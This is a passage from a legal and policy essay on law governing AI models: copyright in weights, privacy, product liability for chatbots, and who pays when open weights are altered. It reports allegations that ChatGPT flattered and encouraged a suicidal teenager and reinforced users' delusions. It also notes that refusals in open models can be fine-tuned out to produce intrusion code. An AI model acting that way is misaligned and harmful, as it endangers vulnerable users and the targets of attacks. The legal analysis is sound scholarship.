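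The comparison is strained when a work takes 176 attempts to produce, since an MP3 player plays the same song every time. But luck doesn't plausibly explain the melodies, so there is good evidence that the model had learned them. It is harder to say whether something that comes out so rarely should count as a copy. The court held that a reproduction doesn't have to be repeatable. Lemley and Cooper's test might well give the opposite answer, because the work was hardly straightforward to extract. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat blog, proposes another limit, that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium.

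The Suno judgment is unusually useful for comparing rules on models with rules on outputs, because the court ruled separately on four acts.

| Act | Law applied | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings to train the model, in the US | US | Infringement, and not fair use |
| Keeping the trained model on servers in Germany | German and EU | Infringement, because the weights contain the works |
| Offering the model to users in Germany | German and EU | Infringement, even if nobody retrieves a work |
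| Producing the songs | German and EU | Infringement by Suno, not by the user |

The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception doesn't cover any training on protected works. Most commercial training in Europe would then require a licence. Suno can appeal. The ruling is less strict on developers whose models memorise nothing, or reproduce a work only when a user steers them to it with suggestive prompts. A court would have to assess those providers as intermediaries.

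### When the text was never in the weights

The EU's Court of Justice could settle much of this for all member states, but it has not yet ruled on a generative AI case. The first to reach it is *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher says that Google used its articles to train Gemini and that the chatbot then reproduced them. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published an advisory opinion, which does not bind the judges.

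Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that EU law generally allows training on protected works under the text and data mining exception. This position is much more favorable to developers than the Munich court's. But Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

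Szpunar concentrated on retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while answering and adds them to its input. An article's text can then appear in the answer even if it was never in the weights. He would ask whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, and whether the answer repeats the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may use the facts alone. The provider would be responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

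A rule on weights would not cover this kind of copying, while a rule on outputs covers both memorised and retrieved articles. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending before the Court. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice in this case, they will have other chances to consider weights.

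### Do weights contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If weights contain personal data, even storing them is "processing", which needs a legal basis. The people the data describes may also be able to demand that it be corrected or deleted.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models contain no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and learns relationships between them, and that neither a token nor a weight contains information about a particular person. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but thought that such attacks could take disproportionate effort. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the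 model, and that unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 requires authorities to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To qualify, the probability that someone could extract personal data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An open-weight model is harder to defend as anonymous because attackers can examine the file for as long as they like.

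The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better. The Hamburg paper is right that no single weight holds a name, but the weights together may still hold one. The Munich court found song lyrics in the weights as a whole, even though no single weight holds a song. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, followed the Board in guidance it completed in July 2025, which explains how developers can test whether personal data comes out of their models.

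Two court decisions in 2025 bear on how privacy law treats weights, but neither settles it. In May, the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. That ruling was about training, not finished weights. In September, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for someone who can identify the people behind it but not for a recipient who can't. By the same logic, a weights file might contain personal data for a laboratory that can extract it, but not for a small business that only runs the model.

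### Filtering an answer or deleting a model

If only the output is unlawful, a hosted provider can block it and keep the model. A filter that recognises the nine songs would stop GPT-4o from reciting them. But the lyrics would still be in the weights, and according to Hogan Lovells, the Munich court also ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model but left the problem to the provider. OpenAI could buy a licence, retrain the model without the songs or move the weights to another country. If it moved the weights, it would still need the filter for answers to German users.

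The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required it to delete those pictures and any facial recognition models it developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar term in 2023 over its use of facial recognition in its shops.

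It was enough for the FTC that Everalbum had built its models with data it had obtained or kept deceptively. The agency didn't have to show that anyone could recover a photograph from them. This reasoning closely resembles the argument Getty lost in London, and it is the opposite of Hamburg's view that unlawful training doesn't make the model itself unlawful. But the three orders are settlements, so they don't show whether a court would have imposed deletion on a company that fought it.

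They also involved specialised models that a company could rebuild fairly cheaply. Deleting a general-purpose model over a few thousand photographs would destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of work and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. The European Data Protection Board allows authorities to order a model's deletion only if it is proportionate. It mentions fines and partial deletion of the training data among the alternatives. Deletion is also much less useful once other people have downloaded the weights.

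### What carries over to safety law

These cases make it hard to argue that the law can't reach weights because they are mere mathematics. The Munich court treated a weights file as an unlawful object, and the FTC had models destroyed. But the Munich rulings and the Board's opinion depend on whether protected material is in the file, whereas danger depends on what the model can do. A model may infringe copyright by memorising a novel and threaten nobody, and another may be able to find a flaw in a hospital's software without having memorised anything. Removing a memorised recipe for a nerve agent wouldn't achieve much if the model could work out the recipe from ordinary chemistry.

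The FTC's approach is the easier one to adapt, because it depends on how a company made the model. If a law required a licence for very large training runs, a regulator could order an unlicensed developer to delete the resulting weights without proving that they were dangerous. But the regulator could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed the rules.

The methods of proof used in copyright cases carry over only partly to safety testing. In both GEMA cases, the court decided what the weights contained largely by examining the model's outputs, and safety testers look for dangerous abilities in much the same way. But the Munich court considered it important that the prompts were simple and open-ended, because it wanted to know whether the provider or the user was responsible for the output. Safety testers also have to try manipulative prompts, because attackers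 will use them.

Copyright law also has a remedy that safety law lacks, which is licensing. If OpenAI buys a licence from GEMA, its copy of the lyrics becomes lawful without any change to the weights. A permit to publish a dangerous model would make the publication legal but would not make the model any safer.

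## Is the defective product the model, the application or the answer?

Copyright and privacy law protect people whose work or personal details went into a model. People injured by a chatbot are usually not among them, so they rely on the general law of accidents, including the rules on defective products. A chatbot has three parts that could be defective: the model, whose behaviour comes from training; the application around it, with its age checks, filters and memory; and the answer that caused the harm. Courts readily compensate people injured by defective machines but hesitate when the harm came from ideas, so a case can depend on which part the victim blames.

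### Negligence, strict liability and two tests for a bad design

To win a negligence case, a victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Under strict product liability, whoever sells a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* observes that strict liability matters most when ordinary tort law would leave the victim with nothing. The usual justification is that businesses can spread the cost of accidents over all their customers, while a victim can rarely find out what went wrong in the factory.

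American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a cracked bottle, and it rarely matters for AI because every copy of a weights file is the same. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. A design defect is a flaw in the design that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous.

Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In practice the victim usually points to a precaution the maker left out, and the omission is a defect if

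*B* < Δ*L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, including any loss of usefulness, and Δ*L* is the reduction in expected injuries.

California lets a victim use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. The consumer-expectations test works well for a car whose brakes fail, because people know what brakes should do. It is harder to apply to chatbots, because most people have used them for only a few years and many know they are unreliable. The risk-utility test requires more technical evidence, but if an AI company used the missing precaution elsewhere in its product, that may provide some of the evidence.

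### A mushroom book and a flight chart

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam.

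Sneed distinguished the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. So a reader might have a product liability claim for poisoning by toxic ink, but not for poisoning caused by following wrong information in the text. Sneed feared that strict liability would discourage people from writing about anything that could lead to an injury. The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous physical activities, but he saw no clear way to draw that line, for example between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live well.

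The plaintiffs' stronger argument compared the encyclopedia to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. One case involved a chart that left out the highest hill near a landing site. Sneed called a chart a technical tool, like a compass, and said the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. He added that software might also be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

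A chatbot falls between the compass and the book. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is edible. The answer is a sentence, as in the encyclopedia, but the program produced it for that mushroom, much as an instrument gives a reading. Sneed's worry about discouraging authors is also weaker when nobody wrote the sentence, though liability could still make developers withhold useful information.

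*Winter* also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. That holding should help AI developers less, because Putnam only distributed someone else's work, whereas a developer trains the model that produces the answer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Setzer spoke mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

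In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go ahead. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway drew on a case in which a Florida judge had treated Lyft's app as a product after its design allegedly distracted a driver who then hit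 someone. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it.

Content and design are hard to separate when the injury comes through words. Conway reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. This reasoning works well for the missing age check, which is a defect because of the conversations it lets children reach, but which a court can assess without judging what was said in them. It works less well for the human mannerisms, which consist of words that the model produces. If a chatbot's manner of speaking counts as design, lawyers can turn many complaints about answers into complaints about design.

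Conway came closest to setting a rule for models in her decision on Google. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the model behind Character.AI and supplied technology and computing power for it. Under Florida law, a component's maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped to build it into the product and this made the product defective. Conway said that Google would not be a supplier just because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia had alleged much closer involvement, so Conway let the claim proceed. This distinction protects a company that publishes a research paper, but it probably gives less protection to one that publishes weights, since the app's maker installs the file the company released.

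Conway also let the negligence claim proceed, because the defendants had allegedly released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. She let the claims for failure to warn and deceptive practices proceed too, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why the resemblance mattered. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early rulings like hers may give plaintiffs false hope.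 The criticism of the speech ruling is partly fair, because people read ideas in chatbots' answers. But even if the answers are speech, a claim about age checks could survive.

*Garcia* remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no appeal court reviewed it. On 7 January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the settlements also covered lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

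### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-4o. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that GPT-4o was defective under both design tests, and describes faults in every part of the product and in how OpenAI tested it.

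| What the Raines allege | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules for the model said to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume good intentions | Mostly training |
| The model flattered users and agreed with them, even in a crisis | Training |
| The memory feature was on by default and stored personal details | Application |
| OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations | Application |
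| ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him practical information | Answers |
| OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week | The company's procedures |

The allegation about ending conversations is probably the strongest under the risk-utility test. The Raines say that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and stopped the conversation, so OpenAI had the technology for a safer design. OpenAI's software had rated 23 of Adam's messages as more than 90% likely to concern self-harm. But by the Raines' own account, the software gave a score of 0% to his last photograph, which showed obvious danger. OpenAI could also argue that cutting off someone in distress may make things worse. A jury would need expert evidence on both points.

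The Raines also rely on OpenAI's test results. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns. These results are a good reason not to judge answers in isolation, since many replies might look acceptable alone and the danger might appear only over a long conversation. The lower score suggests a weakness in the model, although an application that limited or monitored long conversations could have reduced the harm.

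Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back in Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI cites misuse of ChatGPT and limits on its liability in its defence. Foreseeable misuse is a weak defence to a design claim. The Raines quote Altman saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", which makes it hard to argue that Adam's general kind of use was unforeseeable. OpenAI can more easily dispute that the design caused his death.

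In February 2026 a California court brought *Raine* and similar cases together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in San Francisco Superior Court. There were twelve cases at that point, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

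Other cases are proceeding in federal court, including a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estate is suing over his suicide, while a state case concerns his mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the estate's suit.

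A duty is harder to establish when the victim never used the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Conway based the duty in *Garcia* on a general risk that the defendants created and could control. If another Florida judge follows that reasoning, OpenAI may not be able to end the case by showing that it didn't know this gunman's plans.

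### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, and that the suits contain long identical passages.

According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks, in breach of consumer protection laws. A state can bring such a claim without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that its design is defective. It has to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, so those statements matter as much as the model or the application.

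The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is largely a complaint about training, but the harm they describe came from answers that allegedly reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and wants rules for the whole industry.

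The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That restriction would apply to the model, although much of the alleged harm came from a chatbot's answers. Judges normally fit an order to the violation they have found, and misleading parents about a chatbot is only distantly related to research on future models. California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in is more closely related to such research.

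Oregon's suit, filed in November, more clearly concerns the application. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state blames inadequate age checks and parental controls. OpenAI could fix both without retraining its models.

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed by a Facebook post can therefore sue whoever wrote it but generally can't sue Facebook. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

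Plaintiffs in social media cases work around Section 230 by suing over the design or operation of a platform. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees many of these cases in California, has said that Section 230 does not apply if plaintiffs do not try "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist", as Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. Lawyers in chatbot cases have a similar reason to blame the application, which also helps them avoid *Winter* and the First Amendment.

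Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than social media companies because no outside person supplies the new paragraphs a chatbot writes. A company could reply that the model only rearranges what users wrote in their prompts and other people wrote in the training data. This is plausible if a user asks for a summary of a defamatory article, but much less so if the model invents an accusation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, but his remark is not binding.

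Retrieval is a harder case, because the company could have immunity for one sentence of a chatbot's answer and not for the next. If the chatbot quotes a web page exactly, it resembles a search engine, and the company has a good argument for immunity. If it combines four pages into a false statement that appears in none of them, the company helped to create the falsehood.

Companies can also win without Section 230. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the answer was false and that its terms warned of errors (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In *Garcia*, the defendants' motions didn't rely on Section 230.

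### The EU's new product law and an American bill

EU law has made a distinction much like the one in *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction and sued. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice is not a defective product.

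Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules, still excludes information but expressly covers software. Its preamble lists AI systems as software and treats installed and online software alike. A hosted chatbot is therefore a product, even though the words in a digital file are not. A court will still have to decide whether a bad answer is mere information, as in *Krone*, or evidence that the software is defective. The second reading makes more sense if the software produced the answer, because otherwise the directive would cover chatbots but exclude the most obvious way they can hurt people.

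Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning. Compensation covers not only physical injury but also medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots.

The directive also makes several kinds of business liable, including the maker of a defective component, which could be a model that another company builds into its app. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it back on the market is also liable. How these businesses should share a loss is a separate question.

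Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If a company then builds the software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer developer, can be liable for a defect in it. The exemption protects a hobbyist who posts a small model. It is less clear how it applies to a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its other services, because that company may well be acting commercially.

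Victims will find it easier to prove a case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the victim shows that this is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. These rules could help victims a great deal in AI cases, because the developer holds the test results and even its own engineers may not know why a model gave a particular answer.

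The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules, at least until its provider substantially modifies it. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, so their protection may start later.

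The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products or services by classifying them as products. It would let victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. States could keep stronger protections.

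The bill covers more kinds of harm than the directive, including financial and reputational injury. But a defective design claim under the bill depends on whether there was a reasonable alternative design. That is closer to the risk-utility test than to the directive's test of the safety people may expect. Neither would make a developer liable for every harmful answer, since liability would still require a defect, a missing warning or some other fault. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

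### When the safeguard comes off

An invented example shows what happens when a developer applies the risk-utility test to open weights. Suppose a company hosts a chatbot that is expected to cause $20 million of injuries a year. A filter would cost $3 million a year and prevent half of them:

$20 million × 50% = $10 million saved

The saving is more than the cost, so leaving out the filter is a design defect.

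Now suppose the company publishes the weights, and users strip out the filter in 80% of the cases that lead to harm. The filter can help only in the other 20%:

$20 million × 20% × 50% = $2 million saved

This is less than the filter costs, so the company can omit it and still pass the test. Above the break-even point of 70%, the company has no duty to include the filter. This result is perverse, because the company has less reason to supply a safeguard when it is easier to remove.

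A court can avoid this by treating the release itself as a design choice and comparing it with hosting:

| Choice | Injuries | Filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host with the filter | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| Publish without the filter | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| Publish with the filter | $18 million | $3 million | $21 million |

Hosting is $7 million a year cheaper than the better of the two open releases. If all other costs are equal, publishing is the defective choice unless openness brings benefits worth at least that much. Openness does have benefits, but their value is hard to estimate in dollars.

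The result also depends on whether attackers would switch to another model. If hosting prevents $10 million of injuries but half of them happen anyway through another company's open model, hosting saves only $5 million. Subtracting the filter's $3 million cost leaves an advantage of $2 million. A developer would want the court to account for this switching, while a victim would say that a company shouldn't escape liability because a competitor might have caused the same injury.

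The developer's best objection is that a hosted model is a different product from open weights, not an alternative design for them. A convertible gives less protection than a saloon car when it rolls over, but courts don't usually call convertibles defective for lacking a fixed roof. If a court accepted the comparison, the victim would have to show that the developer could have made a safer open model, perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data rather than relying on a filter that users could delete.

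## Who should pay when a released model is altered or misused?

A court that finds a model defective still has to decide who pays, and several people may have handled a published model before it causes harm. In case (c) of the hospital break-in, the attacker used an open-weight model that a stranger had fine-tuned to write intrusion code. Suppose also that a start-up found the stranger's version online and sold access to it as a tool for testing network security, and that the attacker was a customer whose break-in cost the hospital $30 million.

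### Five possible defendants

| Party | What it could have done | The hospital's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test whether fine-tuning unlocks hacking, or keep the weights private | Other people's choices came between the release and the break-in |
| Modifier | Leave the refusals in, or keep the new version private | Probably anonymous and unable to pay |
| Hosting site | Remove the file after a complaint | It may not have known what the file could do, and may claim Section 230 immunity because someone else supplied it |
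| Start-up (the deployer) | Check customers, filter requests, read the logs | Its checks may have been reasonable, and it may have little money |
| Attacker | Not commit the crime | Hard to find |

The attacker is the most to blame but the least likely to pay. Suppose a jury puts 70% of the fault for the hospital's $30 million loss on the attacker, 15% on the modifier, 10% on the start-up and 5% on the original developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $1.5 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the whole $30 million from the developer, which can then try to recover $28.5 million from the other three. Some American states use one of these two rules, and others use a mixture.

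Joint liability gives victims a strong reason to sue the richest company involved. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had to do with the injury.

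The hospital's claim would also be harder to win if it lost only money. American courts are reluctant to let people sue a stranger in negligence for purely financial loss, so the claim would be stronger if the attack had also injured patients or damaged equipment.

### When a crime comes in between

To recover from anyone except the attacker, the hospital has to show that the defendant should have foreseen this kind of harm and that the attacker's crime doesn't relieve the defendant of responsibility. Older cases often held that a deliberate crime did relieve the defendant. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked from a railway's tank car into a street, and a man struck a match. The court said the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

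Modern courts are more willing to hold a careless defendant responsible for someone else's crime, especially if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington knew that criminals were attacking tenants in the hallways but had let the building's security decline. An intruder robbed and injured a tenant, who sued the landlord and won. The court relied heavily on the fact that only the landlord could protect the hallways.

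That reasoning fits the start-up, which ran the model and could have watched for customers probing a hospital. It fits the original developer less well, because the developer had no control on the day of the attack. The developer could also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same services as everyone else. But *Taamneh* was about knowingly helping a criminal, while a negligence claim alleges only carelessness.

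Foreseeability is an awkward test for a general-purpose model. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling the water. Nearly everything that people do with intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so the seller could be liable for all of it. This is a good argument against relying on foreseeability alone. But a developer whose own testers got working intrusion code out of a model has been warned about a specific crime, unlike the seller. The hospital would still have to prove that publishing the model was unreasonable.

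### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

The law professor Guido Calabresi proposed another way to allocate losses in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, since that party will then take the precaution if it is worth taking. The aim is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, so who behaved worst is secondary.

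In this case the hospital might be the cheapest avoider. Suppose offline backups that would have made the attack harmless cost $300,000 a year, while keeping the weights private would have cost the developer $50 million. The developer's decision affects every hospital, so its cost should be compared with the extra spending on backups that the model makes necessary at all of them. Backups at 5,000 hospitals would cost $1.5 billion a year, but not all of that counts, because hospitals need backups against ordinary criminals too. If the model makes attacks slightly easier, the extra spending might be close to nothing. If it lets amateurs do what only a few experts could do before, the developer is probably the cheapest avoider.

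The start-up may be a better candidate than either. It can check customers and read logs at relatively little cost, without depriving anyone else of the model. In case (b), though, the attacker ran the model on a private machine, so there was no start-up. Once the weights are public, the developer can't ensure that a careful intermediary stands between the model and its users.

### Does publishing the weights end the developer's responsibility?

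A developer might say that its responsibility ended when it published the model's weights, since it could no longer watch or correct what people did with them. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues this loss of control makes open-weight models harder to keep safe.

A developer's lack of control over a released model is a weak defence by itself. Ford no longer controls a car it sold last year, but it can be liable if the brakes fail. A developer has a better defence if someone else altered the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it knew the factory ran its machines that way. By analogy, a developer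 that trained its model to refuse harmful requests shouldn't have to pay for harm caused by someone else training the refusals out.

New York has qualified that rule in two ways. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard go ahead because there was evidence that the maker had deliberately built it to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it held that the maker of a meat grinder might have to warn users about removing the guard, even if it wasn't liable for the removal. A warning would do little good here, because the attacker wants to remove the safeguards. *Lopez* is more useful to the hospital, because developers publish weights partly so that others can alter them, and stripping out the safeguards can take only minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open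 weight models*. The developer can answer that it invited people to adapt the model for medicine or Welsh, which doesn't require removing the refusals.

The hospital's best argument is that the developer should not have released the file, knowing it could never be withdrawn. The hospital can argue this without claiming that the developer should have stopped the stranger.

Ball thinks this kind of argument would turn almost any liability regime into strict liability for open weights, because a developer can always put stronger safeguards on a closed model. That overstates the law of negligence, which doesn't require the safest possible product. A court should also count what the public gains from openness. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to find and fix vulnerabilities. Still, Ball is right that a jury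 may give too little weight to the interests of the thousands of businesses that found the model useful, since they won't be in the courtroom with the injured hospital.

The developer also has a defence on causation if the attacker could have switched to another model. If ten equally capable models were already available, the hospital would struggle to prove that this release made any difference. The defence is weaker for the first company to publish a new capability, and weaker still if several companies release similar models in the same week and each cites the others' models as alternatives.

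Publishing a model should neither make its developer automatically liable for misuse nor shield it from liability. A developer should normally not be liable if, before release, it fine-tuned its own model for hacking and found that it helped attackers no more than existing models did. A developer that skipped this test, or published the model after seeing a large jump in ability, shouldn't escape liability just because a criminal later altered or misused it.

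### When the loss is bigger than the company

Damages can deter a company only if it expects to pay them. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, therefore argues that regulation works better than liability when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks they create. It also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after someone is hurt.

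Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $50 million a year is well worth buying. But a company worth $10 billion won't buy it, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $10 billion, making its own expected loss only $10 million a year.

More generally, a company expects to pay

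*p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *A*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the harm, *q* is the chance that victims trace it to the company and win, *H* is the harm and *A* is what the company is worth.

| Company | Expected payment per year | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay for everything, and victims always win | $200 million | Yes |
| Worth $10 billion, and victims always win | $10 million | No |
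| Can pay for everything, but victims win one time in five | $40 million | No |

If victims always win, the company has to be worth at least $50 billion before the precaution pays for itself. Alphabet, which owns Google, is worth many times that. In this example, the possibility of bankruptcy weakens a small developer's incentive to take the precaution but not that of a company as large as Alphabet, although a large company could hold a risky model in a thinly funded subsidiary to limit its liability.

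The last row of the table is a particular concern for open weights because, without a provider's logs, investigators may never learn which model wrote the code. Publishing weights can lower *q* as well as raise *p*.

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive, because an insurer would charge far less to a company that took the precaution. But probably no one would insure a single developer for $200 billion. A regulator that knew which precautions worked could require them, whatever the company was worth. Companies usually know more about that than officials do, which is why Shavell favoured using regulation and liability together.

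### Punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen

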